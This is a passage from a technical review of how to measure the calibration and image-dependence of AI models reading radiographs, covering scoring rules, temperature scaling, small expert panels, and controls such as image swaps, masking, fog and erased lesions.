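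The same problem affects three-to-two films. Suppose a share π of all radiologists would report an opacity on a film, and a panel of five splits three to two. The odds that the majority reported the opacity are π³(1 − π)² to π²(1 − π)³, or π to 1 − π, so the probability is π. The next radiologist will therefore match the majority with probability π² + (1 − π)². If π were 60%, this would be only 52%. The observed 63% requires a π of about 75% (or 25%), so radiologists as a whole are less evenly divided on a typical three-to-two film than the panel was.

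Elangovan and colleagues' expectation that any classifier, human or machine, will score about 60% on such films seems too strong. A model could learn which answer most radiologists prefer, whereas each radiologist gives only one opinion. If π is 75%, a model that always gave the preferred answer would match the panel's majority 75% of the time and beat the average radiologist by 12 points. Elangovan and colleagues cite simulations by Richie and colleagues in which models had an F1 of 67% and humans 57%, but think chance could explain such results.

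A model can even exceed the usual agreement between experts if it learns the habits of the particular people who labelled the data. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reports this for recordings of the brain's electrical activity, where agreement between experts is usually 82% to 88%. Models exceeded that range on a collection labelled by one team, because they could learn to reproduce that team's judgement. On a second collection with more varied labels, they only approached the top of the range.

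The exact limit depends on what the investigator scores against. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) distinguishes scoring against a randomly chosen annotator, against a majority vote and against the whole distribution of votes. Against a random annotator, no model can have an error rate below 1 − max p, where max p is the share of annotators who would give the most common answer. If a film divides radiologists 60 to 40, every model must therefore be wrong at least 40% of the time.

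### Scoring by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever experts themselves score poorly. For a test of confidence, the investigator should report, at each level, the number of films, how many are positive, and the model's accuracy and average confidence. Their study collected answers but not confidence. Based on the accuracies in the table, if Gemini 3 had been 95% confident on every film, it would have been overconfident about opacities by 6 points on unanimous films and 36 points on three-to-two films.

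The number of positive films matters because when radiologists all agree, they often agree that nothing is wrong. All five radiologists agreed about cardiomegaly on 162 films, but only six of those were films where they agreed it was present. A model that always answered "no" would have been right on 96% of the 162, and Gemini 3 was right on 91%. Its F1 on these films was 0.35, compared with 0.70 for the radiologists, but six positive films are too few to measure that difference well.

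Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in about 200,000 screening mammograms. The AI system's accuracy was 25 points below the human score on cases where the doctors had disagreed and 42 points below it where they had agreed. This evidence is weaker because no independent doctor had read the mammograms. The researchers simulated one by picking at random from the labels that made up the reference standard, which guarantees a human score of 100% on unanimous cases.

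The investigator should not use the same votes to group the films and to score the model, just as when selecting films for a study. An investigator with only one panel can split it. Inoshita divides each item's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the limit and the other to score the model. With five radiologists, this leaves three votes for grouping and two for scoring.

### The Brier score

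The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. The investigator averages it over all cases, and a lower score is better. Suppose three of five radiologists report an opacity, and one model gives it a probability of 95% while another gives it 60%.

| Stated probability | Score against the majority label | Expected score against a random future expert |
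|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.3625 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

The majority label is 1, so the scores in the first column are 0.05² and 0.40². The second column assumes that 60% of all experts would report the opacity. If p is that share and q is the stated probability, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is 0.24 for both models. No model can avoid it, because the next expert's reading can't be known in advance. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. It is 0.35², or 0.1225, for the first model and zero for the second.

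If p now stands for the share of such films on which a CT scan finds an opacity, then by the same formula 95% is a better statement than 60% when p is above 77.5%, the midpoint between them. The votes alone are not enough to tell whether p is that high.

Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns that even perfect forecasts, which match the true probabilities, do not normally score zero. When the true probabilities in the simulations were spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect forecasts had a median score of 0.167. Scores from different sets of cases are also hard to compare. Forecasts that were 10 points too high scored 0.064 in a set where most outcomes were easy to predict, while perfect forecasts scored 0.168 in a harder set. For the same reason, a model will usually have a worse Brier score on divided films than on unanimous ones,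 even if its confidence is equally good on both.

Authors also use the name for slightly different calculations. Tao and colleagues compare the model's probabilities directly with the vote shares, which removes the p(1 − p) term. They then add up the squared differences over all possible answers, which doubles the result for a yes-or-no finding, so the model that stated 95% would score 0.245.

A common alternative, the log score, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer that occurred. It also rewards honest probabilities, but one dissenting vote makes it infinite if the model stated 100%. Language models state 100% often enough that the Brier score is more practical.

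### Expected calibration error

After sorting a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, the investigator calculates expected calibration error (ECE) as

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy in group m − average confidence in group m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Suppose a model has an average confidence of 95% on 60 films and is right on 48 of them (80%). On another 40 films its average confidence is 70%, and it is right on 30 (75%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5, or 11 percentage points.

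Baan and colleagues argue that investigators should not use expected calibration error (ECE) when people disagree about the right label, because it penalised their artificial predictor for matching the vote shares exactly. The predictor could have avoided the penalty only by assigning 100% confidence every time, which would have misrepresented what people think.

Investigators who object to the majority label can keep expected calibration error (ECE) and change the label. Tao and colleagues draw one annotator's label at random for each case, calculate ECE, and average the result over 100 draws. By this measure, a model with 60% confidence in the majority reading on films that divide experts 60 to 40 has almost no error. But ECE still averages over cases with the same confidence, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

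Baan and colleagues therefore propose three measures that compare a model with the votes on each case. The first is the difference in entropy, which measures how undecided the model is compared with the annotators. The second is whether the model ranks the possible answers in the same order as the annotators do. The third, DistCE, is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. On a film where 60% of the votes are for an opacity, the measures give these results:

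| Model's probability of an opacity | Entropy difference (bits) | Same ranking | DistCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.68 | Yes | 0.35 |
| 60% | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | No | 0.20 |

The entropy difference misses the mistake in the last row, because a model that leans 60 to 40 against the experts' majority has the same entropy as the experts. The ranking misses the overconfidence in the first row, and for a yes-or-no finding it is the same as accuracy against the majority. DistCE detects both problems and is the most useful of the three for radiology.

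### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is a common way to correct an overconfident model. The investigator divides the model's internal scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. For a yes-or-no finding, this raises the odds to the power 1/T. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so a temperature of 2 changes the odds to √19, or about 4.4 to 1, and the confidence to 81%. Every film at 95% moves to 81%, whether the panel was unanimous or divided, so the correction can fix the model's average confidence but doesn't help it distinguish ambiguous films from clear ones.

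Baan and colleagues applied a temperature of 2 to a language model that judged pairs of sentences. ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but average DistCE fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The model made fewer very large errors, but it also matched the votes closely in fewer cases. To show what a good result would look like, the researchers built two artificial predictors, each from 20 randomly chosen votes out of the 100 on every pair. The two predictors had almost identical patterns of error. The language model made many more large errors than either, both before and after the temperature was applied.

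Researchers usually choose the temperature that best fits the majority labels, which tends to leave the model too confident about divided cases. Tao and colleagues compared this with fitting the temperature to the vote shares, using CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs of everyday objects with about 51 human labels each. For one network, switching from majority labels to vote shares raised the temperature from 2.03 to 3.18 and cut ECE against a random annotator from 4.29% to 1.51%. More flexible corrections did not help when fitted to majority labels.

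One randomly chosen vote per photograph was enough to fit the temperature, and gave an ECE of 1.53%. This is encouraging for radiology, where votes are expensive. The temperature is a single number fitted to thousands of cases, so the randomness in individual votes averages out. Tao and colleagues also tested skin images, but they simulated nine dermatologists' votes per image from the typical confusions for each diagnosis, which made every melanoma equally ambiguous. Real melanomas vary in ambiguity, so the method still needs a test on real medical votes.

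*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compares temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to vote shares. In all nine combinations of model and data, the temperature fitted to vote shares had the better Brier score against the vote shares of other cases. Dogah chose that temperature to minimise the same score, so the size of the difference is more informative than its direction. The difference was 0.002 to 0.003 on the CIFAR-10H photographs, where people mostly agree, but 0.045 to 0.134 on pairs of sentences that people found ambiguous. Divided radiographs are probably more like the sentences.

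The two kinds of target conflicted for one of Dogah's language models. Fitting it to the votes improved its Brier score from 0.184 to 0.140 but worsened its ECE against the majority labels from 0.091 to 0.130. An investigator who looked only at ECE would have rejected the version that better matched human opinion.

Dogah also suggests that the loss grows with model size, but the evidence is weak. All the models were small and old, and the trend reversed on one set of sentences. On the other set, the largest model was right only 53% of the time, compared with 75% for the smallest, so its larger loss may have come more from its poor accuracy than from its size.

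Corrections with more than one adjustable number can do better if the investigator fits them to votes. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tested a 12-parameter correction on severity ratings of cyberbullying messages. Fitted after training, it recovered most of the annotators' label distribution, so matching disagreement may not require a new model. However, the task used text, not images, and such a correction can only use distinctions already present in the model's probabilities.

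### Effects on the ranking of models

Temperature scaling keeps a model's yes-or-no probabilities in the same order, so it can't change ordinary AUC or AUC weighted by vote share. Replacing majority labels with votes can change AUC, and *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* gives more examples of how this changes model rankings. When the researchers trained simple classifiers to detect cardiomegaly on CheXpert films, one based on an older network, VGG-16, came third of four on ordinary AUC (0.717) but first on weighted AUC (0.694). They also tested average precision, which measures how many of a model's top-ranked cases have the finding. Among the ten leading CheXpert models, the one with the lowest ordinary average precision for cardiomegaly (0.599) had the second-highest weighted score (0.665). Average precision depends heavily on the top-ranked cases, so a few split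 votes among them could produce much of this jump.

When the researchers redrew the votes at random, weighting also made the ranking by average precision significantly more stable on eight of nine tasks, a clearer benefit than for AUC. This stability is a good reason to prefer the weighted measure, but a stable ranking can still be wrong if the panel members make the same mistake.

### Correcting for a small panel

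Vote shares from a small panel vary by chance, which makes a good model look worse than it is. If a share p of all experts would report a finding and n of them vote independently, the expected squared distance between the model's probability q and the observed vote share is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/n.

With one vote, this is the expected Brier score from before. If p is 60%, the second term falls from 0.24 with one vote to 0.048 with five, 0.012 with 20 and 0.0024 with 100.

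Because p is unknown, the investigator can subtract v(1 − v)/(n − 1) in place of p(1 − p)/n, where v is the observed vote share. Dividing by n − 1 corrects for the tendency of small panels to look more united than the population they come from. When a panel splits three to two, the correction is 0.24/4, or 0.06. A model that stated 95% gets 0.1225 − 0.06 = 0.0625, and a model that stated 60% gets −0.06. A negative distance makes no sense for one film, but the errors cancel over many films. If every film in a set divided experts 60 to 40, the corrected averages over all the panel's possible votes would be 0.1225 and zero, which are the correct values.

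The correction works only if the average includes all the films. If the investigator applies it only to films with three-to-two votes, the perfect model's average will be −0.06, because the panel's chance variation is no longer random when films are selected by those same votes. The investigator should group films by a different set of votes, as with scores by level of agreement.

The correction needs at least two votes per film. Two are enough to estimate an average over many films, so a study with a fixed budget can have a few readers judge many films. Reliable conclusions about a particular film require many more votes on that film.

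DistCE has no equally simple correction, because it uses absolute distances. Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model does best by stating its true probability, but this holds only if the vote shares are close to exact. Suppose 70% of radiologists would report an opacity, and a panel of five votes. A model that states 70% has an expected DistCE of 0.173, but one that states 80% does better, at 0.167. With a single vote, stating 100% would be best. Their data has 100 votes per case, which makes the problem negligible, but with five readers the squared distance is safer.

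Small panels inflate estimates of the limit on accuracy, as they do for AUC. If radiologists as a whole are evenly divided on every film, the majority on a five-person panel still averages about 69% of the votes, so an investigator who relied on the observed votes would set the limit at 69% instead of 50%. Inoshita studied emotion labels with only about 3.4 annotators per text and found that estimates of the lowest possible error rate ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. Depending on the estimate, disagreement explained anywhere from less than half of a classifier's errors to all of them. The only claim that passed all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable.

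### Copying the experts' mistakes

A model can match the experts' vote share perfectly by repeating their mistakes. If 40% of radiologists overlook a faint opacity, a model that reliably detects it still scores best against the votes by assigning it a 60% probability. This is a serious objection to scoring against votes whenever the image is evidence about a fact.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows how annotators' errors bias a test of calibration. Let a be the chance that an annotator reports disease in a healthy patient, and b the chance that the annotator reports it in a patient who has it. Among cases to which the model gives the same probability, if a share m have the disease, the annotator will report it in a share

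a + (b − a)m.

If a model correctly gives a group of patients a 95% chance of disease, a reader with the 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity used earlier will report disease in about 77% of them (0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95). The model will therefore look overconfident by about 18 points. A majority of three such readers will report disease in about 85%. Adding patients, averaging votes or taking a majority vote does not generally remove this bias.

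If the investigator knows a and b from cases with a biopsy or a CT scan, they can reverse the formula to recover the 95%. But this fails if the same tumours are hard for both the readers and the model, because the formula assumes that readers' errors are unrelated to the model's confidence once the patient's true state is known.

A better check is to score the model's confidence against verified outcomes. Suppose radiologists split 60 to 40 in favour of an opacity on each of 100 films, and CT scans find an opacity in 70 of the 100 patients. Model A assigns every film a 60% probability of an opacity. Model B assigns 90% to 60 films, 54 of which have an opacity, and 40% to the other 40, 16 of which have one.

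| | Average squared distance from the experts' 60% | Brier score against CT | Average probability, opacity on CT | Average probability, no opacity on CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.22 | 60% | 60% |
| Model B | 0.07 | 0.15 | 79% | 50% |

Model A matches the experts exactly and adds no information to theirs. Model B predicts the experts less accurately but the scan results more accurately, and the last two columns show that its predictions partly distinguish the films on which the majority is wrong. The standard error of the difference in Brier scores is about 0.02, so 100 verified films are enough to detect an advantage of this size. The investigator should randomly select patients for scanning within each level of agreement, including unanimous agreement. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* also recommends adding clinical outcomes to expert labels,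 because models can now match the labels about as well as experts do.

If one model scores better against the scan and another against the votes, any claim about disease should rest on the scan. Where experts disagree about the category itself, as with borderline plasma cells, matching the vote share is a reasonable aim, although some votes will be slips. Inoshita allows for slips by assuming that each annotator sometimes gives an answer unrelated to the item. In a reader study, the investigator can measure slips more directly by having each reader judge some images twice.

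## Testing whether confidence responds to the image

A model can give perfectly calibrated answers without looking at the image. Suppose a study tests for an enlarged heart on 100 films, 80 of which show one, and for pneumothorax on another 100, 20 of which show it. A model could ignore the films and use only these rates, giving every heart film a probability of 80% and every pneumothorax film 20%. Across all 200 films, its accuracy would be 80%, its calibration error zero and its AUC 0.80. Within each finding, its AUC would be only 0.5, because every film gets the same probability.

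A model can also guess the answer from the wording of the question. Gurram (2026) points out in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* that the standard sets of medical image questions mostly ask about findings that are present, which rewards a model for answering "yes" to whatever the question names. A study of confidence therefore needs controls that change the image while keeping the question the same.

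### Swapping the radiograph

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five systems received the film and the question, two language models received only the question, and a simple classifier received only the film. For 452 questions, a radiologist had marked the finding with a box, so the right answer was always "yes". Another 1,400 had a more even mix of answers, and 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the film correctly.

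For the questions about findings, the researchers replaced each film with one from another patient. In a same-label swap, the correct answer stays the same. In an opposite-label swap, the finding is present on one film and absent on the other. A perfect reader would give the same answer after a same-label swap and a different answer after an opposite-label swap.

| System | Accuracy, all questions | Correct answers changed, same label | Correct answers changed, opposite label |
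|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no image) | 55.3% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (no image) | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Image-only classifier (findings only) | 72.2% | 17.7% | 59.5% |

The text-only MedGemma scored higher than two models that were given the films. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything, and Mistral changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. The other three multimodal models used the films, but they kept roughly half of their initially correct answers after the finding changed.

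The difference between the last two columns equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement films. It is zero for any model that always gives the same answer, whatever the mix of questions. The categories also held on 1,380 questions about CheXpert films. However, the swap changes more than the finding, because the two patients differ in other ways. A model could respond to a chest drain, for example, instead of the pneumothorax it treats.

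On the 452 questions where every finding was present, the text-only MedGemma scored 91.8%. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 100%. On the 1,976 questions that require the film, the text-only model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 53.0%, and the best multimodal model scored 10.4 percentage points higher. The text-only model's probabilities had an AUC of 0.59 over all questions but exactly 0.50 within each finding, as in the opening example.

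### Hiding the finding

Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out either the region the radiologist had marked or a region of the same size elsewhere. They used token probabilities to measure the models' confidence in their correct answers, then compared confidence in the answers that changed when the marked region was blacked out with confidence in those that did not.

| System | Changed, marked region hidden | Changed, other region hidden | Confidence if the answer changed | Confidence if it did not |
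|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 82.3% | 93.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Image-only classifier | 6.3% | 2.8% | 68.7% | 91.2% |

Confidence on the original film was somewhat lower when the answer depended on the marked region than when it did not, although the researchers did not test the difference statistically. High confidence is therefore not a sign that a model has relied on the right part of the film.

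This doesn't prove that confidence ignores the image. Even a good reader's less confident answers should change more often, because an answer that is barely a "yes" changes more easily when any part of the image disappears. Evidence outside the box can also support a correct answer. Two radiologists checked 120 of the boxes, and one judged that only 58 covered the finding's main location, while the other judged that only 47 did.

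Two radiologists read a balanced set of 200 films, half with the finding and half without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the eight systems scored 50.0% to 73.0%. The systems that used the films had sensitivities close to the radiologists' but raised many more false alarms. The radiologists saw the films at 512 × 512 pixels, while the systems received them at 224 × 224, so the missing detail may explain some of the gap.

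Hiding the marked region changed 38% of one radiologist's correct positive answers and 13% of the other's. For the three multimodal models that used the films, it changed 21% to 28%. Both radiologists kept most of their answers, but without this human baseline, an investigator might have expected a good reader to change nearly all of them.

The researchers also had three radiologists read 80 films that all showed the finding. The radiologists scored 59% to 81%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% because it always answers "yes". Any comparison with radiologists should therefore also include films without the finding.

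### Measuring the change in confidence

The swaps above test the model's answers, but *Separating Capability from Confidence* proposes a measure for its confidence, called counterfactual confidence grounding AUC. The investigator replaces each image with another real image that changes the correct answer to the same question, and keeps the cases where the model was right about the first image and wrong about the second. A case scores 1 if confidence fell, 0.5 if it stayed the same and 0 if it rose. If confidence fell on 40 of 100 such cases, stayed the same on 50 and rose on 10, the average would be 0.65. An average of 0.5 means that confidence fell no more often than it rose.

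A stricter version counts only cases where the model gave the same answer to both images, so a change of wording can't explain the change in confidence. For yes-or-no questions the two versions are identical, because a model that goes from right to wrong must have given the same answer to both images.

The researchers trained two small models to answer medical questions and then measured their stated confidence. The stated confidence scored 0.52 and 0.50, so it hardly responded to the substitution. A separate estimator that read the models' internal values scored 0.78 and 0.82 on the same answers. On six other data sets, the estimator averaged only about 0.63, and for one model its results varied a lot between training runs. The internal values evidently contained information about the image that the stated confidence did not reflect, but an estimator trained on one data set may not extract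 it reliably on another.

Like any AUC, the measure does not reflect the size of the change. It also leaves out every case where the model correctly changed its answer. For a yes-or-no finding, the investigator should also report the average probability of the finding on the original films and on the replacement films, using all the cases.

Blank images may lower a model's confidence just because they look strange. Replacing the original with another real image avoids this problem, though blank images are useful for checking whether a model detects that there is nothing to read. In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026), models answering yes-or-no medical questions had an average confidence of about 79% with no image or a black one, and 90% with a random image from the same collection. Some of the confidence with random images could be reasonable, since a confident "no" makes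 sense if the new image shows a different part of the body.

*Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows why real and blank images belong in the same test. The models could choose a BI-RADS category or "none of the above". After the researchers removed or spoiled the mammogram, MedGemma kept choosing a category with about 95% confidence. A Qwen model almost always chose "none of the above", which was correct for the spoiled images, but it did the same with real mammograms. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) adds an image cut into small squares that are then shuffled, which keeps local texture but destroys the layout.

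### Making an image harder in steps

An investigator can control how ambiguous an image is by starting with a clear one and adding blur or noise in steps. The investigator still knows the right answer, but the image provides less evidence for it. As accuracy falls, confidence should fall with it, until the model gives only the base rate. If 20% of films in the study show an opacity, the right probability of an opacity for a completely black film is 20%, which means 80% confidence in "no opacity". Marking this down for not being 50% would be a mistake.

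Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 everyday photographs and asked five small models which of four objects was inside a red box. One of them, Qwen3-VL-2B, was right 99% of the time on clear photographs, 74% when visibility was 15.6 metres, 38% at 7.8 metres and 25% at 3.9 metres, no better than guessing. Its stated confidence was still 90% at 1.95 metres.

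To measure the delay, the researchers divide the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway to chance by the visibility at which confidence has done the same. The base-10 logarithm of this ratio is the "blind-spot width". Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy was halfway down at 12.4 metres, but its confidence had not fallen that far even at 1.95 metres, so the width was at least log₁₀(12.4/1.95), or 0.80. Visibility would have had to become more than six times worse before confidence was also halfway down. Three of the other models had similar results. The fifth was underconfident throughout, but its confidence followed its accuracy.

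The yes-or-no results are more worrying for radiology. When the researchers asked whether the object was, for example, a dog, the confident models answered "no" to almost everything in the thickest fog. Their average confidence, measured from token probabilities, was 92% to 100%, but half of those answers were wrong. When they could also answer that the image was too unclear, these models did so on at most 10% of the yes-or-no questions at 7.8 metres, compared with at least 85% of the four-way questions. A model tested only on yes-or-no findings might similarly report a clear lung on an unreadable film.

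The steps have to cover the range where accuracy falls. Fauzan and Surya also tried the five fog levels of a standard software package, and accuracy stayed within 5 points of its value on clear photographs. Those levels alone would not have shown how confidence behaves when a model fails. A small pilot with radiologists and the model can find the right range for each.

An average curve can also look sensible when the curves for individual images do not. In *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, Muhamath (2026) gradually covered the part of a photograph needed to answer a question. In 92% of 176 sequences, a small model's confidence rose at least once as more of the evidence disappeared. The investigator should therefore track confidence on each image through every step, as well as averaging over images.

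### Adding and erasing findings

An investigator who inserts an artificial finding into a real scan knows the correct answer and controls how visible the finding is. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) placed small bright spots of fixed size and contrast in CT slices, then measured how well a simple detection rule distinguished locations with the spots from the same locations without them. A reader study could do the same with a nodule at five levels of contrast, including zero.

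The insertions must look real, or readers may learn to spot the editing. In *LesionStudio* (2026), a physician found 26 of 30 lesions inserted into nuclear medicine scans. The physician's ratings distinguished inserted lesions from natural ones about as well as guessing (AUC 0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.64). This is encouraging but not strong evidence, because it comes from one reader and the interval is wide.

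Erasing a finding is harder to verify. Gurram used image-editing software to remove lesions from medical images, including colonoscopies, chest films and breast ultrasounds. As a control, the software left the lesion in place and edited an area of the same shape elsewhere. Nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, still reported 41% to 62% of the erased findings.

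Two trainee physicians then read a sample of the images without knowing which ones the software had edited. They reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images. The software had therefore often left signs of disease, and some of the answers counted as the models' mistakes may have been correct. The evidence is stronger for colonoscopy, where the physicians' readings suggested that the erasures had worked and the leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

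A model can do well on erased images just by answering "absent" more often. Gurram therefore measures how often a model denies or refers the finding after the real erasure and subtracts how often it does so after the control edit. If a model does so on 55% of erased images and 20% of controls, the difference is 35 points. The leading models scored 27 to 47 points, and a small model that Gurram trained on edited images scored 76. Models that do well on edited images still need to be tested on real disease. The small model missed all 48 pneumothoraces in a new group of patients, partly because its first stage of training had included only four positive images.

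### What the confidence curves should look like

A simple model of perception predicts how confidence should change as an image becomes clearer. Suppose a reader chooses between two answers, and the evidence from each image equals its true strength plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Positive evidence favours the right answer and negative evidence favours the wrong one. The further the evidence is from zero, the more confident the reader should be.

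| True strength | Right answers | Average distance from zero, right answers | Average distance from zero, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 |

Confidence in right answers should rise as the image becomes clearer, and confidence in wrong answers should fall. Noise rarely outweighs strong evidence, and when it does, the margin is usually small. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues call this pattern the "folded X" in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026). They found it in multimodal models that compared the contrast, size or shape of simple figures, and they measured confidence as the difference between the model's internal scores for the two answers. In harder visual reasoning tasks, this difference still helped predict which answers were right, but the folded X disappeared. Reading a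 radiograph is probably closer to the harder tasks.

If a model's confidence in wrong answers rises as the image becomes clearer, the investigator should look at those images. The model may be relying on a misleading feature, the label may be wrong, or the lesion may look like another disease, as in the skin images that both dermatologists and networks misclassified. Confidence that stays flat while accuracy falls is simpler to interpret, because it means the model isn't detecting the loss of evidence.

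Each step needs several different images. A model with no randomness gives the same output for the same picture, so repeating a picture would not show how its confidence varies. Kumaran and colleagues instead varied irrelevant details, such as the position of the figures. In a radiology study, the investigator could insert the same nodule into many films.

A morph is a series of images that changes gradually from one category to another. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, generated 300 pictures between a duck and a rabbit and showed them to people and to eight image classifiers. For each, they fitted the curve

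P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − α₀))),

where α is the share of rabbit in the mixture, α₀ is the point at which both answers are equally likely, and β is the steepness. The classifiers generally switched to "rabbit" earlier than people did, and their curves were steeper.

If the model switches labels at a different point from the readers, the difference is like that between a strict and a lenient haematologist counting plasma cells. Where the boundary is a matter of convention, this difference doesn't show that the model sees less well. The steepness of the curve matters more for confidence. If 70% of readers would call a picture a rabbit and the model gives "rabbit" a probability of 98%, the model is overconfident about what the next reader will say. This comparison requires the curve for the whole group, which may be shallow even if every reader switches abruptly, because they switch at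 different points.

### Two readings or too little information

The famous drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit is a bistable image, meaning it supports two stable readings. It contains enough detail for both, so a sharper copy would not rule either out. A badly blurred photograph of a duck has only one correct reading but too little detail to identify it.

A question with two options can't separate these problems, because "50% duck, 50% rabbit" is a sensible answer to both. If a model instead has to divide 100% among duck, rabbit, cat and dog, it should assign about 50% each to duck and rabbit for the bistable drawing, and about 25% to each animal for a hopelessly blurred photograph.

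*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of LLaVA on the original drawing and on 50 new pictures that change from one animal to the other when rotated. Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of the new pictures produced the switch. The controls were pictures of a duck beside a rabbit and pictures of one animal alone.

The models usually named only one animal, as people do. Near the switching point, the representative model gave about 10% of the probability to answers naming more than one animal, compared with at least 98% on the two-animal controls, so a reluctance to write lists doesn't fully explain the single names. The probabilities of the two names could be close even when the model gave only one, and an investigator who recorded only the answer would miss that uncertainty.

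Hints also changed the answer, but their effect depended on the image. Telling the model that the name started with "r" made "rabbit" much more likely for the ambiguous drawing, but had almost no effect when the picture showed only a duck. In a study of ambiguous films, a patient history that mentions a cough could similarly shift the model's probability of pneumonia.

The comparison with people was partly indirect. The researchers added a red circle to the drawing and found that the models favoured the rabbit when the circle was near the rabbit's mouth and the duck when it was near the beak. These locations resembled where people looked in a published eye-movement study. The researchers did not measure whether the models' probabilities matched the proportion of people who report each animal, which a test of confidence would need. In earlier work, models behaved less like people. *Vision-Language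 Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (2026) describes a benchmark of 29 bistable images on which twelve models relied heavily on language habits.

### Recalling a famous figure

Well-known illusions often appear online with explanations, so a model may recognise the figure and repeat what people are supposed to see. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested this with 300 newly drawn pictures of 25 illusions. Some showed the ordinary illusion, some reversed the elements that cause it, and the controls left those elements out. If a model responds to the picture, its illusory answer should reverse when the elements are reversed and disappear when they are absent.

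Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rarely gave the illusory answer when Watanabe asked for the physical facts, such as which line is actually longer. They often gave it when asked how the picture looked, even after learning the truth. With extended reasoning, Sonnet's answers followed the picture for 16 of the 25 illusions. But for five figures, at least one of the models also reported the illusion in the controls. Both reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of their answers about a version of the Kanizsa figure that doesn't produce one. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether the effects were as strong as in people.

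*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) uses similar controls for 27 illusions. It also changes the true sizes, lengths or contrasts in steps, which can show whether a model detects that the famous answer has become false.

Another way to avoid recall is to use an obscure figure. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) showed people and models a short sloping line and asked which of 11 dots it would hit if extended. The answer is the top dot, but only six of the 131 people chose it, and the average choice was between the fourth and fifth dots. Five models made errors in the same direction, and models tested separately could not name the illusion.

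The researchers conclude that the models share a human bias, but the design makes this hard to establish. The right answer is the top dot, so every error has to be in the same direction. A model that always chose the middle dot would score 5 on the study's scale, which runs from 0 (correct) to 10. Three of the models scored between 4.9 and 5.2, compared with 4.15 for people. A better test would put the right answer in the middle of the column, as the researchers recommend.

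Tests of the internal workings of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, give somewhat better evidence that its wrong answer wasn't just a failure to detect the line. The image-processing part of the model encoded the angle accurately, and the correct dot was briefly the leading answer until later stages replaced it. Asking the model to ignore prior knowledge did not help. If a radiology model has a similar problem, its stated confidence could be wrong even when it has detected the finding.

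A model may recall published teaching films, just as it may recall famous illusions. An investigator who must use these films can add altered versions that look familiar overall but lack the finding, after radiologists have confirmed that it is gone.

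## Setting a rule for handing cases to a human

A model should answer a case itself only if its chance of being wrong is below the cost of a handover divided by the cost of an error. Let e be the chance of error, L the cost of an error and r the cost of a handover, which is mostly a radiologist's time. If the model answers, the expected cost is eL. If it hands the case over and the radiologist always gets it right, the cost is r. Answering is cheaper when eL < r, or

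e < r/L.

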